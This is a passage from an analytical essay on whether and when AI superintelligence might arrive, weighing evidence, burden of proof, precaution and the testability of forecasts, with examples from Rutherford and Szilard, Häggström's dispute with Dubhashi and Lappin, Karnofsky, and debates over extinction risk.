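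If somebody had found a proof in 50 of the impossible worlds, 150 worlds would remain, and the probability would rise to about 67%. The likelihood ratios in the two cases are 1/0.95 and 1/0.5. These inputs are only illustrations, since nobody can measure them, but they show how much the probability depends on the chance that somebody would have found a proof.

| Chance that a proof would exist by now if superintelligence were impossible | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
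|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 51.3% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 69.0% | 95.2% | 99.4% |

If superintelligence were unattainable, the chance that we would have a proof of this by now is probably closer to 5% than to 50%, because a technology can be out of reach without any theorem forbidding it. No theorem forbids drilling a hole to the centre of the Earth. People might likewise never build superintelligence because it needs more computing power than they could ever supply, or because it poses a thousand separate difficulties and they only ever solve nine hundred. It is hard to see how anyone could turn such obstacles into a proof. If there is a 10% chance that a proof could capture the obstacle, and a 50% chance that somebody would have found that proof by now, the chance of having a proof is 5%. With the same 50% chance of finding it, that figure could reach 50%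 only if a proof could capture every possible obstacle.

A proof can also take a long time to find. Inventors had been trying to build perpetual-motion machines for centuries before physicists formulated the conservation of energy in the 1840s. Such machines had always been impossible, but until then nobody could derive this from an established general law of energy.

A believer could answer that the search for an impossibility proof has been unusually thorough. Lucas, Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues all tried, and critics found serious gaps in each attempt. This is a fair point about how hard people have looked, but someone who has already raised her probability because no proof exists shouldn't raise it again for each failed attempt.

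Most writers who have tried to prove that AI cannot outthink humans on all fronts have looked for limits on what computers can compute or learn. Hardly anyone has tried to prove that superintelligence would cost too much. The lack of a proof is therefore better evidence against a logical barrier than against a practical one.

### The missing proof of arrival, and the missing machine

Some sceptics point out that nobody has proved that superintelligence will come. If they mean that it therefore won't, their argument is even weaker. People almost never have a proof that a new technology will arrive, even when it does. In 1890, nobody could have proved from accepted premises that the aeroplane would arrive. DeBoer is right that no computer scientist has equations from which runaway AI follows, but we would expect this whether or not runaway AI was on its way. If the chance of having such a proof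 by now were 1% given that superintelligence will come, the absence of a proof would lower a 50% probability of superintelligence to 49.7%.

The fact that nobody has built superintelligence is better evidence than the absence of a proof. If people are able to build it by 2100, they might have done it already, with, say, a 10% chance. If they aren't, they certainly haven't. The likelihood ratio of seeing no superintelligence is then 0.9, which lowers a 50% probability that people are able to build it by 2100 to about 47%.

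The absence of superintelligence so far is stronger evidence against forecasts of early arrival. A 1990 forecast that it would arrive within forty years, with every year equally likely, implied a 90% chance that it would exist by the end of 2025. Because it doesn't, someone who started out 50% confident in that forecast should now be about 9% confident. The same observation hardly affects a forecast for 2100, because most of the years it covers are still to come.

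Sober also warns that people who fail to observe one thing usually observe something else, and that they should reason from the fullest description of what they saw. A palaeontologist who hasn't found an intermediate fossil may have found other fossils, which could support a common ancestor or count against it. Likewise, besides the absence of superintelligence, we observe chatbots and theorem-proving systems that didn't exist twenty years ago, and the mistakes they make. This evidence could more than make up for the three points lost in the calculation, or add to the loss.

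If superintelligence would have killed everyone as soon as it arrived, nobody could ever have observed it, so its absence may be weaker evidence than the calculation implies. Sober discusses a similar case, a fishing net that can't hold small fish. A catch of large fish from such a net doesn't show that the lake contains no small ones. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this kind of selection, but the correction makes little difference here, because ignoring the absence altogether would only raise the 47% back to 50%.

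### Possible, some day, soon

The lack of a proof that superintelligence is impossible supports the claim that it is possible more than the claim that people will build it some day, and supports the claim that they will build it soon even less. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50% chance of being possible, a 50% chance of arriving some day if it is possible, and a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if it ever arrives. Her overall probability is then 25% that it will arrive some day and 5% that it will arrive within ten years.

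| What she learns | Possible | Some day | Soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| No proof of impossibility, where the chance of having one was 5% | 51.3% | 25.6% | 5.1% |
| No proof of impossibility, where the chance of having one was 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| A proof that superintelligence is possible | 100% | 50% | 10% |

All three probabilities rise in the same proportion, so "soon", which started lowest, gains the fewest percentage points. Even a proof that superintelligence is possible would raise "soon" only to 10%. She would need evidence about money, politics and the rate of progress to raise it further.

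The gap is even wider if "possible" means only that no law of nature rules out such an AI. A proof could establish a barrier in the laws of nature, so the lack of a proof might count for about as much as in the 50% row. But most of the obstacles to people actually building such an AI are ones nobody could prove, so the lack of a proof leaves those obstacles as likely as before.

### Rutherford's moonshine

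On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke about atomic energy at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces the report *The Times* printed the next day. Rutherford discussed experiments in which an accelerator fired protons at atoms. A proton sometimes released much more energy than it had carried, but on average the process lost energy, and he said that anyone who looked to it for a source of power was talking "moonshine".

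Other accounts of the speech differ on how much he meant to rule out. In one, he limited the remark to present means and knowledge. In another, he thought people were unlikely ever to get commercially useful energy from the atom. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

His experiments were good evidence against using proton beams for power, an idea Backreaction compares to making antimatter at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and burning it as fuel. But they were poor evidence that nobody would ever get power from the atom, because they would probably have come out the same way even if another method worked. If proton beams had a 10% chance of revealing a workable method by 1933, assuming one existed, their failure should have lowered a 50% belief in atomic power to about 47%.

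Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, read about the speech in London. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he thought of another method. Nuclei repel protons, which are positively charged, but not neutrons, which have no charge. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, one reaction could set off two more, then four, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about 10^24 reactions. He applied for a patent in 1934.

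Szilard had no evidence that such an element existed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who examines the patent on his blog Restricted Data, finds a good idea mixed with a lot of confusion. The patent relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist, and one of its proposed reactions, in beryllium, would have used energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the scheme before the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938. The first working chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech.

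In 1933 nobody had proved that atomic power was impossible or that it would come, and nobody had built a reactor. Atomic power arrived within a decade. The same was true in 1933 of a chain reaction in beryllium, Szilard's early favourite, but it turned out not to work. An incorrect published figure for the mass of helium had misled him. Szilard could not have used the lack of a disproof to tell which of his ideas was right.

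Stephens's condition that somebody must have looked matters here too. Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements one by one and thought £2,000 would pay for it. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money and couldn't. Without that search, the fact that nobody knew of a suitable element in 1937 was very weak evidence that none existed. Even looking wasn't always enough, since Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without recognising what they had done.

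Rutherford's authority may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that Rutherford saw that neutrons might release nuclear energy and publicly denied it to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise describes him as fearing the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace. Jenkin's theory is hard to confirm. If it is right, Rutherford would have made the same denial whether or not he thought atomic power was possible, and his listeners should have ignored it. In a similar example from Stephens, a friend covers up every bear track near the cabin, so the owner can learn nothing from finding no tracks.

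People now cite the story in arguments about superintelligence. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Fermi dismissed the chain reaction with "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and Rabi objected that 10% wasn't remote. Rabi was right to ask, because people who hear "nuts" are likely to think of a probability much lower than 10%.

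The story is good evidence that an eminent scientist's dismissal does not settle the matter. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence will arrive, since people tell it because atomic power succeeded. To learn how often dismissed technologies succeed, someone would have to list them without knowing how they turned out, and the list would have to include failures such as Szilard's beryllium reactor.

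## Who bears the burden of proof

Believers and sceptics about superintelligence demand proof from each other, often without saying what the proof is for. Rutherford and Szilard could have made the same demand of each other in 1933 about whether atomic energy could be harnessed, and neither could have met it. Who bears the burden can depend on whether people want a proof to settle an argument, to decide what to believe, or to decide whether to let somebody go ahead with something.

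Suppose a woman finds a mushroom in a wood, and her friend tells her it is safe to eat. He owes her a reason because he made the claim, but who made the claim shouldn't determine what she believes. If 95% of the mushrooms that look like this one are edible, she should be about 95% confident that this one is. She should still leave it alone, even though her friend is probably right, because a 5% chance of poisoning is too much to risk for a meal. Likewise, someone can think superintelligence unlikely this century and still want developers to show that their systems are safe.

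### Russell's teapot

In a debate, whoever asserts a claim has to support it. The best-known illustration is from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *Is There a God?* (1952). Russell complained that many religious people expected sceptics to disprove their dogmas. He imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to detect, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could prove him wrong, but he would be talking nonsense if he said that nobody was therefore entitled to doubt it. If people learned about the teapot from schools and ancient books, doubters would seem eccentric, but there would be no more evidence for it.

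Anyone who defends the prediction of superintelligence only by saying that nobody can disprove it makes the mistake Russell described. Believers also cannot rely on how many people agree with them. Russell thought that nobody who had studied history could assume that a widespread belief must have something reasonable about it.

The comparison fails in other ways. Russell invented the teapot so that there would be no evidence for it, while believers in superintelligence can point to machines that already beat people at some tasks. Several companies are also trying to build superintelligence, whereas nobody was trying to put a teapot into orbit. A closer comparison would be a rich company announcing that it was going to launch a teapot. People could reasonably doubt that its rocket would work, but the claim would no longer be absurd.

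The rule also applies to sceptics who say AI will never surpass people. They are making a claim about the entire future and must give reasons for it. A sceptic who is simply not convinced that AI will surpass people has made no claim about its future, so she has nothing to prove. Russell observed this distinction when he wouldn't assert dogmatically that the universe has no purpose, only that there was no evidence of one.

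### Häggström's two hypotheses

In a 2017 blog post about this kind of dispute, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström used the word "vulgopopperianism" for the habit of always finding a reason why the other side has to prove its case. The name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who emphasised that a single black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Vulgopopperians know some Popper, like this asymmetry, and find a similar one in every dispute. They take their preferred hypothesis for granted until somebody conclusively proves the other.

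Häggström had two colleagues in mind, the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist and philosopher Shalom Lappin. In May 2016 they gave a seminar in Gothenburg that attacked his book *Here Be Dragons* along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. As he tells it, all three agreed that superintelligence was possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether people could build it within a century or so. He stated the disagreement as two hypotheses:

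- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard, and human technological progress won't make it attainable by 2100, except possibly by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technological progress will bring it within reach by 2100 if it continues unhampered.

Häggström says that Lappin and Dubhashi treated a superintelligent machine like the black swan. They thought the way to refute H1 was to build one, and that everyone could take H1 to be correct until somebody did. He says they dismissed all the evidence for H2 as showing a "mere logical possibility", including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan the human brain and copy its computational structures onto faster hardware. According to him, they rejected that whole proposal as soon as somebody mentioned a potential complication.

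Häggström then imagines an opponent, "O.V." (the other vulgopopperian), who dislikes H1 as much as Lappin and Dubhashi dislike H2. O.V. says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some concrete obstacle that nobody can get around, such as a theorem showing that the only way to find a superintelligent design is to search blindly through an unimaginable number of possible designs. Until Lappin and Dubhashi produce such an obstacle, O.V. accepts H2 and says that their arguments show only the "mere logical possibility" of H1. Häggström thinks this view is exactly as arbitrary as theirs, and concludes that the reasonable thing is to treat the two hypotheses symmetrically.

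He is right, because he stipulates that exactly one of the hypotheses is true. Their probabilities must therefore add up to 100%, and neither can be the default while people wait for evidence about the other. The comparison with swans is misleading because how people could settle a question doesn't determine how likely each answer is. For example, a single shower would prove that it will rain in London before Christmas, and nobody can refute that prediction until Christmas comes, yet rain is much more likely than no rain. Similarly, one machine could prove H2 at any time, while nobody can confirm H1 before 2100, but this doesn't make H1 more likely.

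Treating the hypotheses symmetrically means asking for the same quality of evidence on both sides, not giving each a 50% probability. If only a finished machine counted as evidence for H2, then by that standard nobody could ever have had grounds to expect any invention before it existed. O.V.'s demand is just as unreasonable, because many of the obstacles that could prevent superintelligence, such as its cost, can't be turned into a theorem.

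### What Dubhashi and Lappin wrote

Dubhashi and Lappin's article *AI Dangers* (2017), which grew out of the seminar, makes a better case than Häggström's account of the seminar suggests. It accepts that superintelligence is possible in principle and gives reasons for thinking it remote. Futurists such as Kurzweil had cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a sign that AI would soon advance rapidly. Dubhashi and Lappin answer that Moore's law concerns hardware and will reach physical limits, and that nothing guarantees that AI will improve at the same rate.

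They also noted that almost all the recent advances in AI had come in narrow tasks such as image recognition, where engineers had large collections of labelled examples. Most data have no labels, and learning from them remained a major open problem. None of the algorithms improved themselves in the way Good had imagined. They doubted that copying the brain would work any better. Scientists had mapped essentially all the connections in a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006, yet still understood little about its simple brain.

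Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that the probability of superintelligence is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". They added that a sensible response to any threat needs a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of its causes. Scientists had both for climate change and gene editing, but not for superintelligence. They thought automation was already threatening people's jobs and that governments should deal with that. They cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in countries like Sweden and the United States over the next few decades.

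So they did offer evidence for H1, and it was reasonable evidence that superintelligence wouldn't arrive in the next few years. It was much weaker evidence about 2100, more than eighty years away. They also wrote that AI advances in irregular spurts that people often fail to anticipate. If so, they could infer little from the state of the field in 2017 about its state several decades later, and they had no basis for a probability as low as "exceedingly small". One of the obstacles they cited was soon overcome. Today's language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and they can do a much wider range of tasks than the image classifiers of 2017.

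### What makes a claim extraordinary

Many sceptics accept that both sides should give reasons but think that believers need far better ones, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, the investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about the claim that AI will kill everyone. He asked those who make this claim for a testable hypothesis and an observation that would prove them wrong. He said their main answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!"

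Russell's teapot would be a sufficient reply if pessimists had only dared people to disprove them, but they also gave reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, and the premises behind them, from the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47, though these counts don't measure how good the premises are. When speakers disagreed about existential risk, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or what causes what, and only 19% concerned present facts. That makes it harder for either side to produce the kind of proof Andreessen wanted.

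Andreessen makes large claims of his own. He writes that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created, and that it may cause the most dramatic economic boom of all time if people let it spread. He supports the forecast with economic theory and the history of earlier technologies, which is reasonable, but nobody has proved that the boom will come. If these kinds of evidence are good enough for his forecast, his opponents may use them too.

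Some people call a claim extraordinary when they mean only that it sounds strange. In the eighteenth century, many learned people refused to believe that stones fell from the sky, although villagers had seen meteorites land. How strange a claim sounds depends on what the listener is used to, and few people have had much experience of machines that outthink them. Strangeness is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it is poor evidence that the claim is false.

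Others mean that the claim has a low base rate, because claims of the same kind rarely turn out to be true. This is a good reason to start with a low probability, but ordinary evidence can sometimes raise it. The chance that a particular number will win a lottery may be one in ten million, yet most people rightly believe a newspaper that prints it as the winner. Newspapers make mistakes, but a mistake would be very unlikely to produce that particular number. "Extraordinary proof" need only mean evidence with an enormous likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which the newspaper report has.

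A claim can also be extraordinary because it conflicts with established science, as perpetual motion does, and people should then demand a great deal of evidence before they believe it. The claim that AI will surpass people on all fronts isn't extraordinary in this sense, because every attempt to show that it conflicts with established science has failed. It does sound strange to most people, and whether it has a low base rate depends on what they compare it with.

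### How low the starting probability should be

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky used several comparisons to judge how heavy the burden of proof was. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and he focused on systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems should be at least as likely as AI that beats people at everything, because they could still be worse than people at some tasks, such as comforting the bereaved. Karnofsky put the chance of such systems at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

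Many people call such numbers too wild, and Karnofsky admits that he did too at first. He thinks they usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, people think of the millions of start-ups that weren't. That gives them a low prior, and she then has to explain why hers is different.

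Karnofsky thought there was a 15 to 30% chance that this would turn out to be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to a civilisation that spread across the galaxy. Comparing this century with one picked at random seemed especially damaging to his view. If humanity lasts for between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the random century has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below one in ten million.

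Karnofsky answers that this century isn't a random one. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history, and the first programmable electronic computers are less than a hundred years old. If people are likely to launch a galactic civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has a chance of about one in 1,000. He concedes that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. To get from one in 1,000 to 15%, he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176.

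However, that burden applies to a much bigger claim than the one about human and machine abilities. AI could surpass people at every task without anybody settling the galaxy, so a sceptic can't use the number of centuries in history to show that AI will probably never outdo them.

A more relevant comparison is based on how long people have tried and failed to build human-level AI. Under a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, people who have failed every year for n years have an m/(n + m + 1) chance of succeeding within the next m years. If AI research started in 1956, people had failed for 65 years by 2021, and their chance of succeeding by 2036 was 15/81, or about 19%. After 2,000 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 15 would have been 0.7%.

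The rule is too generous, since it would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. A report by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then helped to run, used more careful versions of it. Its best guesses for AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35% for 2100. These figures are based only on how long people have been trying, how much they have invested and their lack of success so far. Raising 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds takes good but not extraordinary evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 8, the same as for the bear tracks in the snow.

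Economics gave Karnofsky a better reason for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while transformative AI might make it grow by 100% a year or more. He says this gap makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly sped up, and one model that continues this pattern projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't rely on the model much, because it doesn't fit the industrial revolution very well.

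People also told him that researchers had always said AI was imminent. He replied that the hype about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that for some time afterward few experts had expected it in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow purposes. The early forecasts are still a reason for caution, but one long episode of excessive optimism is weaker evidence than a mistake that every generation repeats.

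Karnofsky relied heavily on his own organisation's reports, as he disclosed, and another researcher could have chosen different comparisons. The starting probability is low if we compare superintelligence with the inventions that people have said would transform the world, because most of them didn't, and higher if we compare it with tasks such as chess and Go, where machines kept improving until they beat everyone. Neither comparison is obviously right, so a reasonable starting probability for this century is anywhere from a few per cent to perhaps a third, but not one in a million or near certainty.

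### When a precaution is worth its cost

A person who isn't sure whether something will happen may still have to decide whether to prepare for it. A common rule is that a precaution is worthwhile when it costs less than the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a flood would do £50 million of damage to a town, and a wall that would keep the water out costs £2 million. If there is a 10% chance of such a flood during the life of the wall, the expected loss is £5 million, so the town should build it. The wall is worth building as long as the chance of a flood is above 4%. Nobody has to prove that a flood is coming, or even think it likely. If the wall would stop only half of the floods, the chance would have to be above 8%.

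The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Someone who gives it a 5% chance of arriving within ten years might pay for research into controlling it but oppose a ban on developing it, because a ban would cost much more. Her decision would also depend on how likely she thought superintelligence was to do harm, and on whether the research or the ban would work.

The rule can justify almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a stranger tells the town that he will cause £1 trillion of damage unless it pays him £2 million. If the councillors think there is even a 1 in 100,000 chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss is £10 million, and under the rule they should pay. If they doubt him more, he can always threaten more damage.

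Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* similarly objects that people can use arguments from catastrophe against almost any new technology, and that a species that avoided every such risk would never invent anything. Synthetic biology might kill us all, and video games might keep us so entertained that we stop having children. Even universal literacy and lower child mortality might already have doomed humanity to dwindle away.

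One reply is that inaction has tiny chances of disaster too. A world that stopped developing AI might lack the vaccine it needed in some future pandemic. Unless people have a reason to think one remote disaster is more likely than another, they can't tell which choice is the cautious one. So they need some evidence before they apply the rule, though much less than a proof.

The objection also applies only when the probability is tiny. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is higher than the flood risk that made the wall worth building. He may be badly wrong, but anyone who rejects his conclusion for that reason is disputing his estimate, not the rule. Dubhashi and Lappin thought the chance was exceedingly small, so they could consistently reject expensive precautions, though their policy depended on that estimate being right.

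### Black holes at CERN

After the seminar, someone asked Dubhashi on Facebook whether superintelligence might deserve attention even if its chance of arriving this century was fairly small. Dubhashi replied sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the possibility that CERN would create a world-ending black hole.

Before the Large Hadron Collider started work in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The collider smashes protons together at very high energies, and a few speculative theories allowed these collisions to create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once. But nobody had observed this evaporation, so Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if the black holes were stable.

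Their answer relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting stars and planets for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. The Earth's survival doesn't quite prove the collider safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through, while one made in the collider might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even the fast ones. If the black holes were dangerous to the Earth, they should have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers can see many that are very old.

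Häggström replied to Dubhashi that this was the crucial difference. Physicists had strong arguments that the collider was safe, while people who dismissed superintelligence had only a hunch that the probability was small. That is a little unfair to the published article, which does give arguments. But those arguments concerned the state of a fast-changing field. Giddings and Mangano could point to stars that had already survived similar collisions, while nobody has comparable evidence of civilisations that built superintelligence and came to no harm.

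Dubhashi asked in return whether people have to work out the probability of every crazy scenario before they may say that other things are more pressing. Nobody can examine every scenario, so people have to choose, and it makes sense to start with those that serious people consider likely or that somebody is deliberately trying to bring about. Superintelligence now meets both criteria, so the sceptics' case for ignoring it is weaker than it was in 2017.

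### Putting the burden on developers

The physicists took on the burden of showing that the collider was safe, and critics of AI companies want those companies to do the same. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Under this proposal, developers who failed to convince scientists would have to stop, even if nobody could prove that their work was dangerous. Public support is a separate requirement from proof of safety, so a company could satisfy every scientist and still have to stop because people didn't want what it was building.

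Some other dangerous industries already bear a similar burden of proof. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they have identified and controlled the main hazards. If inspectors find a gap in the argument, the operator has to fill it. But oil companies can draw on decades of experience with fires and blowouts, while developers of superintelligence would have to make a safety case for something nobody has run before.

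Much then depends on the standard of proof. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Fridman that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as hopeless as building a perpetual-motion machine. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, a guarantee of safety would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has ever managed. If he is right, requiring a guarantee would amount to a permanent ban. Regulators could instead require the risk to be below a fixed level, as they do with aircraft, but they would then have to set that level and say how the risk could be measured.

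Andreessen opposes this approach. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reports that he listed the "Precautionary Principle" and "existential risk" among the bad ideas he blamed for demoralising society for sixty years. In his essay he warned that precaution also harms people, since some of its advocates would go as far as air strikes on data centres. He also expects large companies to use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. He says American banking reform after 2008 was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail, but those banks are now much bigger.

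These drawbacks are serious, and anyone applying the rule about precautions should count them against a precaution. If only the richest companies could afford to write a safety case, two or three of them might end up controlling superintelligence. But the argument doesn't show that the risk is small, and someone who thought it was 10% could accept everything Andreessen says about banks and still want the rules.

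Sceptics who think superintelligence is impossible have less reason to object to a ban than one might expect, since it would forbid something they believe nobody could build. They could fairly fear, however, that officials would be unable to tell superintelligence from ordinary progress and would stop useful systems. A good rule would therefore have to say what developers may not build in terms that an inspector could check before anyone built it.

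## Whether predictions of superintelligence can be tested

Critics say that predictions of superintelligence can't be tested because they don't specify what to look for. This is true of the way people usually word the claim, but more specific wording would meet most of the objection.

### No deadline and no list

Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would refute it. Finding a black swan would confirm the claim "There is a black swan somewhere", but no number of white swans can refute it, because there may be a black one where nobody has looked.

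A single AI system could refute the claim that AI will never surpass humans on all fronts, just as one black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white. The claim that AI will some day surpass humans on all fronts is like the claim that a black swan exists, which no number of white swans can refute. If it hasn't happened by 2100, a believer can still say that it will happen in 2200. Häggström's "vulgopopperians" mistook this asymmetry for a reason to believe the sceptics.

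You can recognise a black swan by looking at one bird, but to recognise AI that has surpassed people on all fronts, you have to check every kind of mental work. Even if AI beat the best humans at 5,000 tasks, a sceptic could always propose another, such as writing limericks in Welsh. The two sides can finish the comparison only if they agree on a list of tasks.

| What the claim includes | "AI will surpass us" | "AI won't surpass us" |
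|---|---|---|
| Neither a task list nor a deadline | Neither confirmable nor refutable | Neither confirmable nor refutable |
| A task list only | Confirmable | Refutable |
| A deadline only | Refutable | Confirmable |
| A task list and a deadline | Both | Both |

If a prediction that AI will surpass people at every task sets a deadline but doesn't list the tasks, a single task at which people still lead on that date refutes it. No number of AI victories can confirm it, because there could always be another task that hasn't been tested. If the prediction lists the tasks but sets no deadline, it is confirmed once AI surpasses people at all of them, but it can't be refuted by AI's failure to do so yet, because AI might still succeed later.

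### Turning a slogan into a forecast

Take the slogan "AI will soon outthink us all". To make it testable, a forecaster has to replace "soon" with a date, "outthink" with a list of tasks and "us all" with a particular group of people. She also has to give a probability, since a statement that AI *may* do something by 2035 is safe whatever happens. Her forecast might read:

*There is a 30% chance that, in a test held on 31 December 2035, AI systems will beat human specialists at all 40 tasks on the attached list. For each task, ten leading practitioners and one AI system will receive the same instructions and the same amount of time. Five judges, who don't know who produced what, will compare the system's work with the best of the ten. The system wins the task if most of the judges prefer its work.*

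The numbers are only an illustration, and some tasks would need different arrangements, since nobody can judge how well a system runs a school from one day's work. But two people who disagree about superintelligence could both accept this forecast's terms, and in 2036 they would know whether it had come true.

If the forecaster publishes her list in advance, developers may train their systems for those 40 tasks and neglect everything else. She could instead publish a list of 2,000 tasks and draw 40 at random on the day of the test. If people still led on 200 of the 2,000, the chance that AI would win all 40 would be about 1.4%. If people still led on 20, the chance would be about 67%. Winning all 40 would therefore be strong evidence that AI leads on nearly all fronts, but the test could easily miss the last few exceptions, and even one would make the all-fronts claim false.

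### Scoring a 30% forecast

If a forecast gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, neither its arrival nor its absence would contradict the forecast. Popper recognised that statements of probability are never strictly falsifiable, and suggested that scientists treat them as refuted when they make the observed results extremely improbable. This rule can refute the claim that a coin is fair if it lands heads 900 times out of 1,000, but it cannot refute a 30% forecast of a single event.

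Weather forecasters have the same difficulty every day. In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring them, and its simplest form is

score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

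Suppose three people forecast whether AI will overtake specialists at each of ten tasks within a year. Clara, a believer, gives every task an 80% chance, while David, a sceptic, gives every task 30%. Emma gives five tasks 90% and the other five 20%. AI then overtakes specialists at six tasks, including all five that Emma thought likely.

| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 | 0.28 |
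| David | (6 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 | 0.33 |
| Emma | (5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 10 | 0.085 |

Clara scored better than David, but both would have done better by predicting 50% every time. Emma scored far better than either because she could tell which tasks AI would master. No single result refuted any of the three, but the scores give a good reason to listen to Emma next year.

The score also rewards honesty. If the real chance of an event is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

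(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is lowest when p equals q. If the chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 90% to attract attention can expect 0.57.

Superintelligence will arrive once at most, so nobody will ever have a meaningful Brier score for predicting it. People can only score forecasts about smaller steps and then trust whoever did well. AI researchers have made many such forecasts, with mixed success. Emma's skill at predicting next year's winners may not help her predict what will happen in 2060. Her ten results may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because one unexpectedly good model could have decided most of them.

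### Barnett and Kokotajlo on falsifiability

People have argued most about whether predictions of human extinction from AI can be tested. In an online discussion of how MIRI warns the public, the researcher Matthew Barnett complained that its staff rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before AI killed everyone. Several of them seemed to put the chance of human extinction this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He thought anyone who understood AI well enough to be so confident should also be able to predict something surprising that others could check in the meantime.

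Yudkowsky answers such complaints by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone playing Stockfish, a leading chess program, can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can predict exactly when. Barnett accepted that such cases exist. He replied that scientists have strong evidence about where chemical reactions settle, for instance, but that he had seen no good argument that AI must settle into one predictable state. Another participant pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will be next month.

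Another objection applied the rule about evidence from the example of bear tracks in the snow. MIRI's staff seemed to have become more confident of doom over the years. If something they observed made them more confident, a different observation should have made them less so, and they should be able to say what that observation would have been. Someone answered that people can also change their minds by reasoning, as a mathematician does when she finds a proof. That is true, but it doesn't explain any confidence they gained by watching language models improve.

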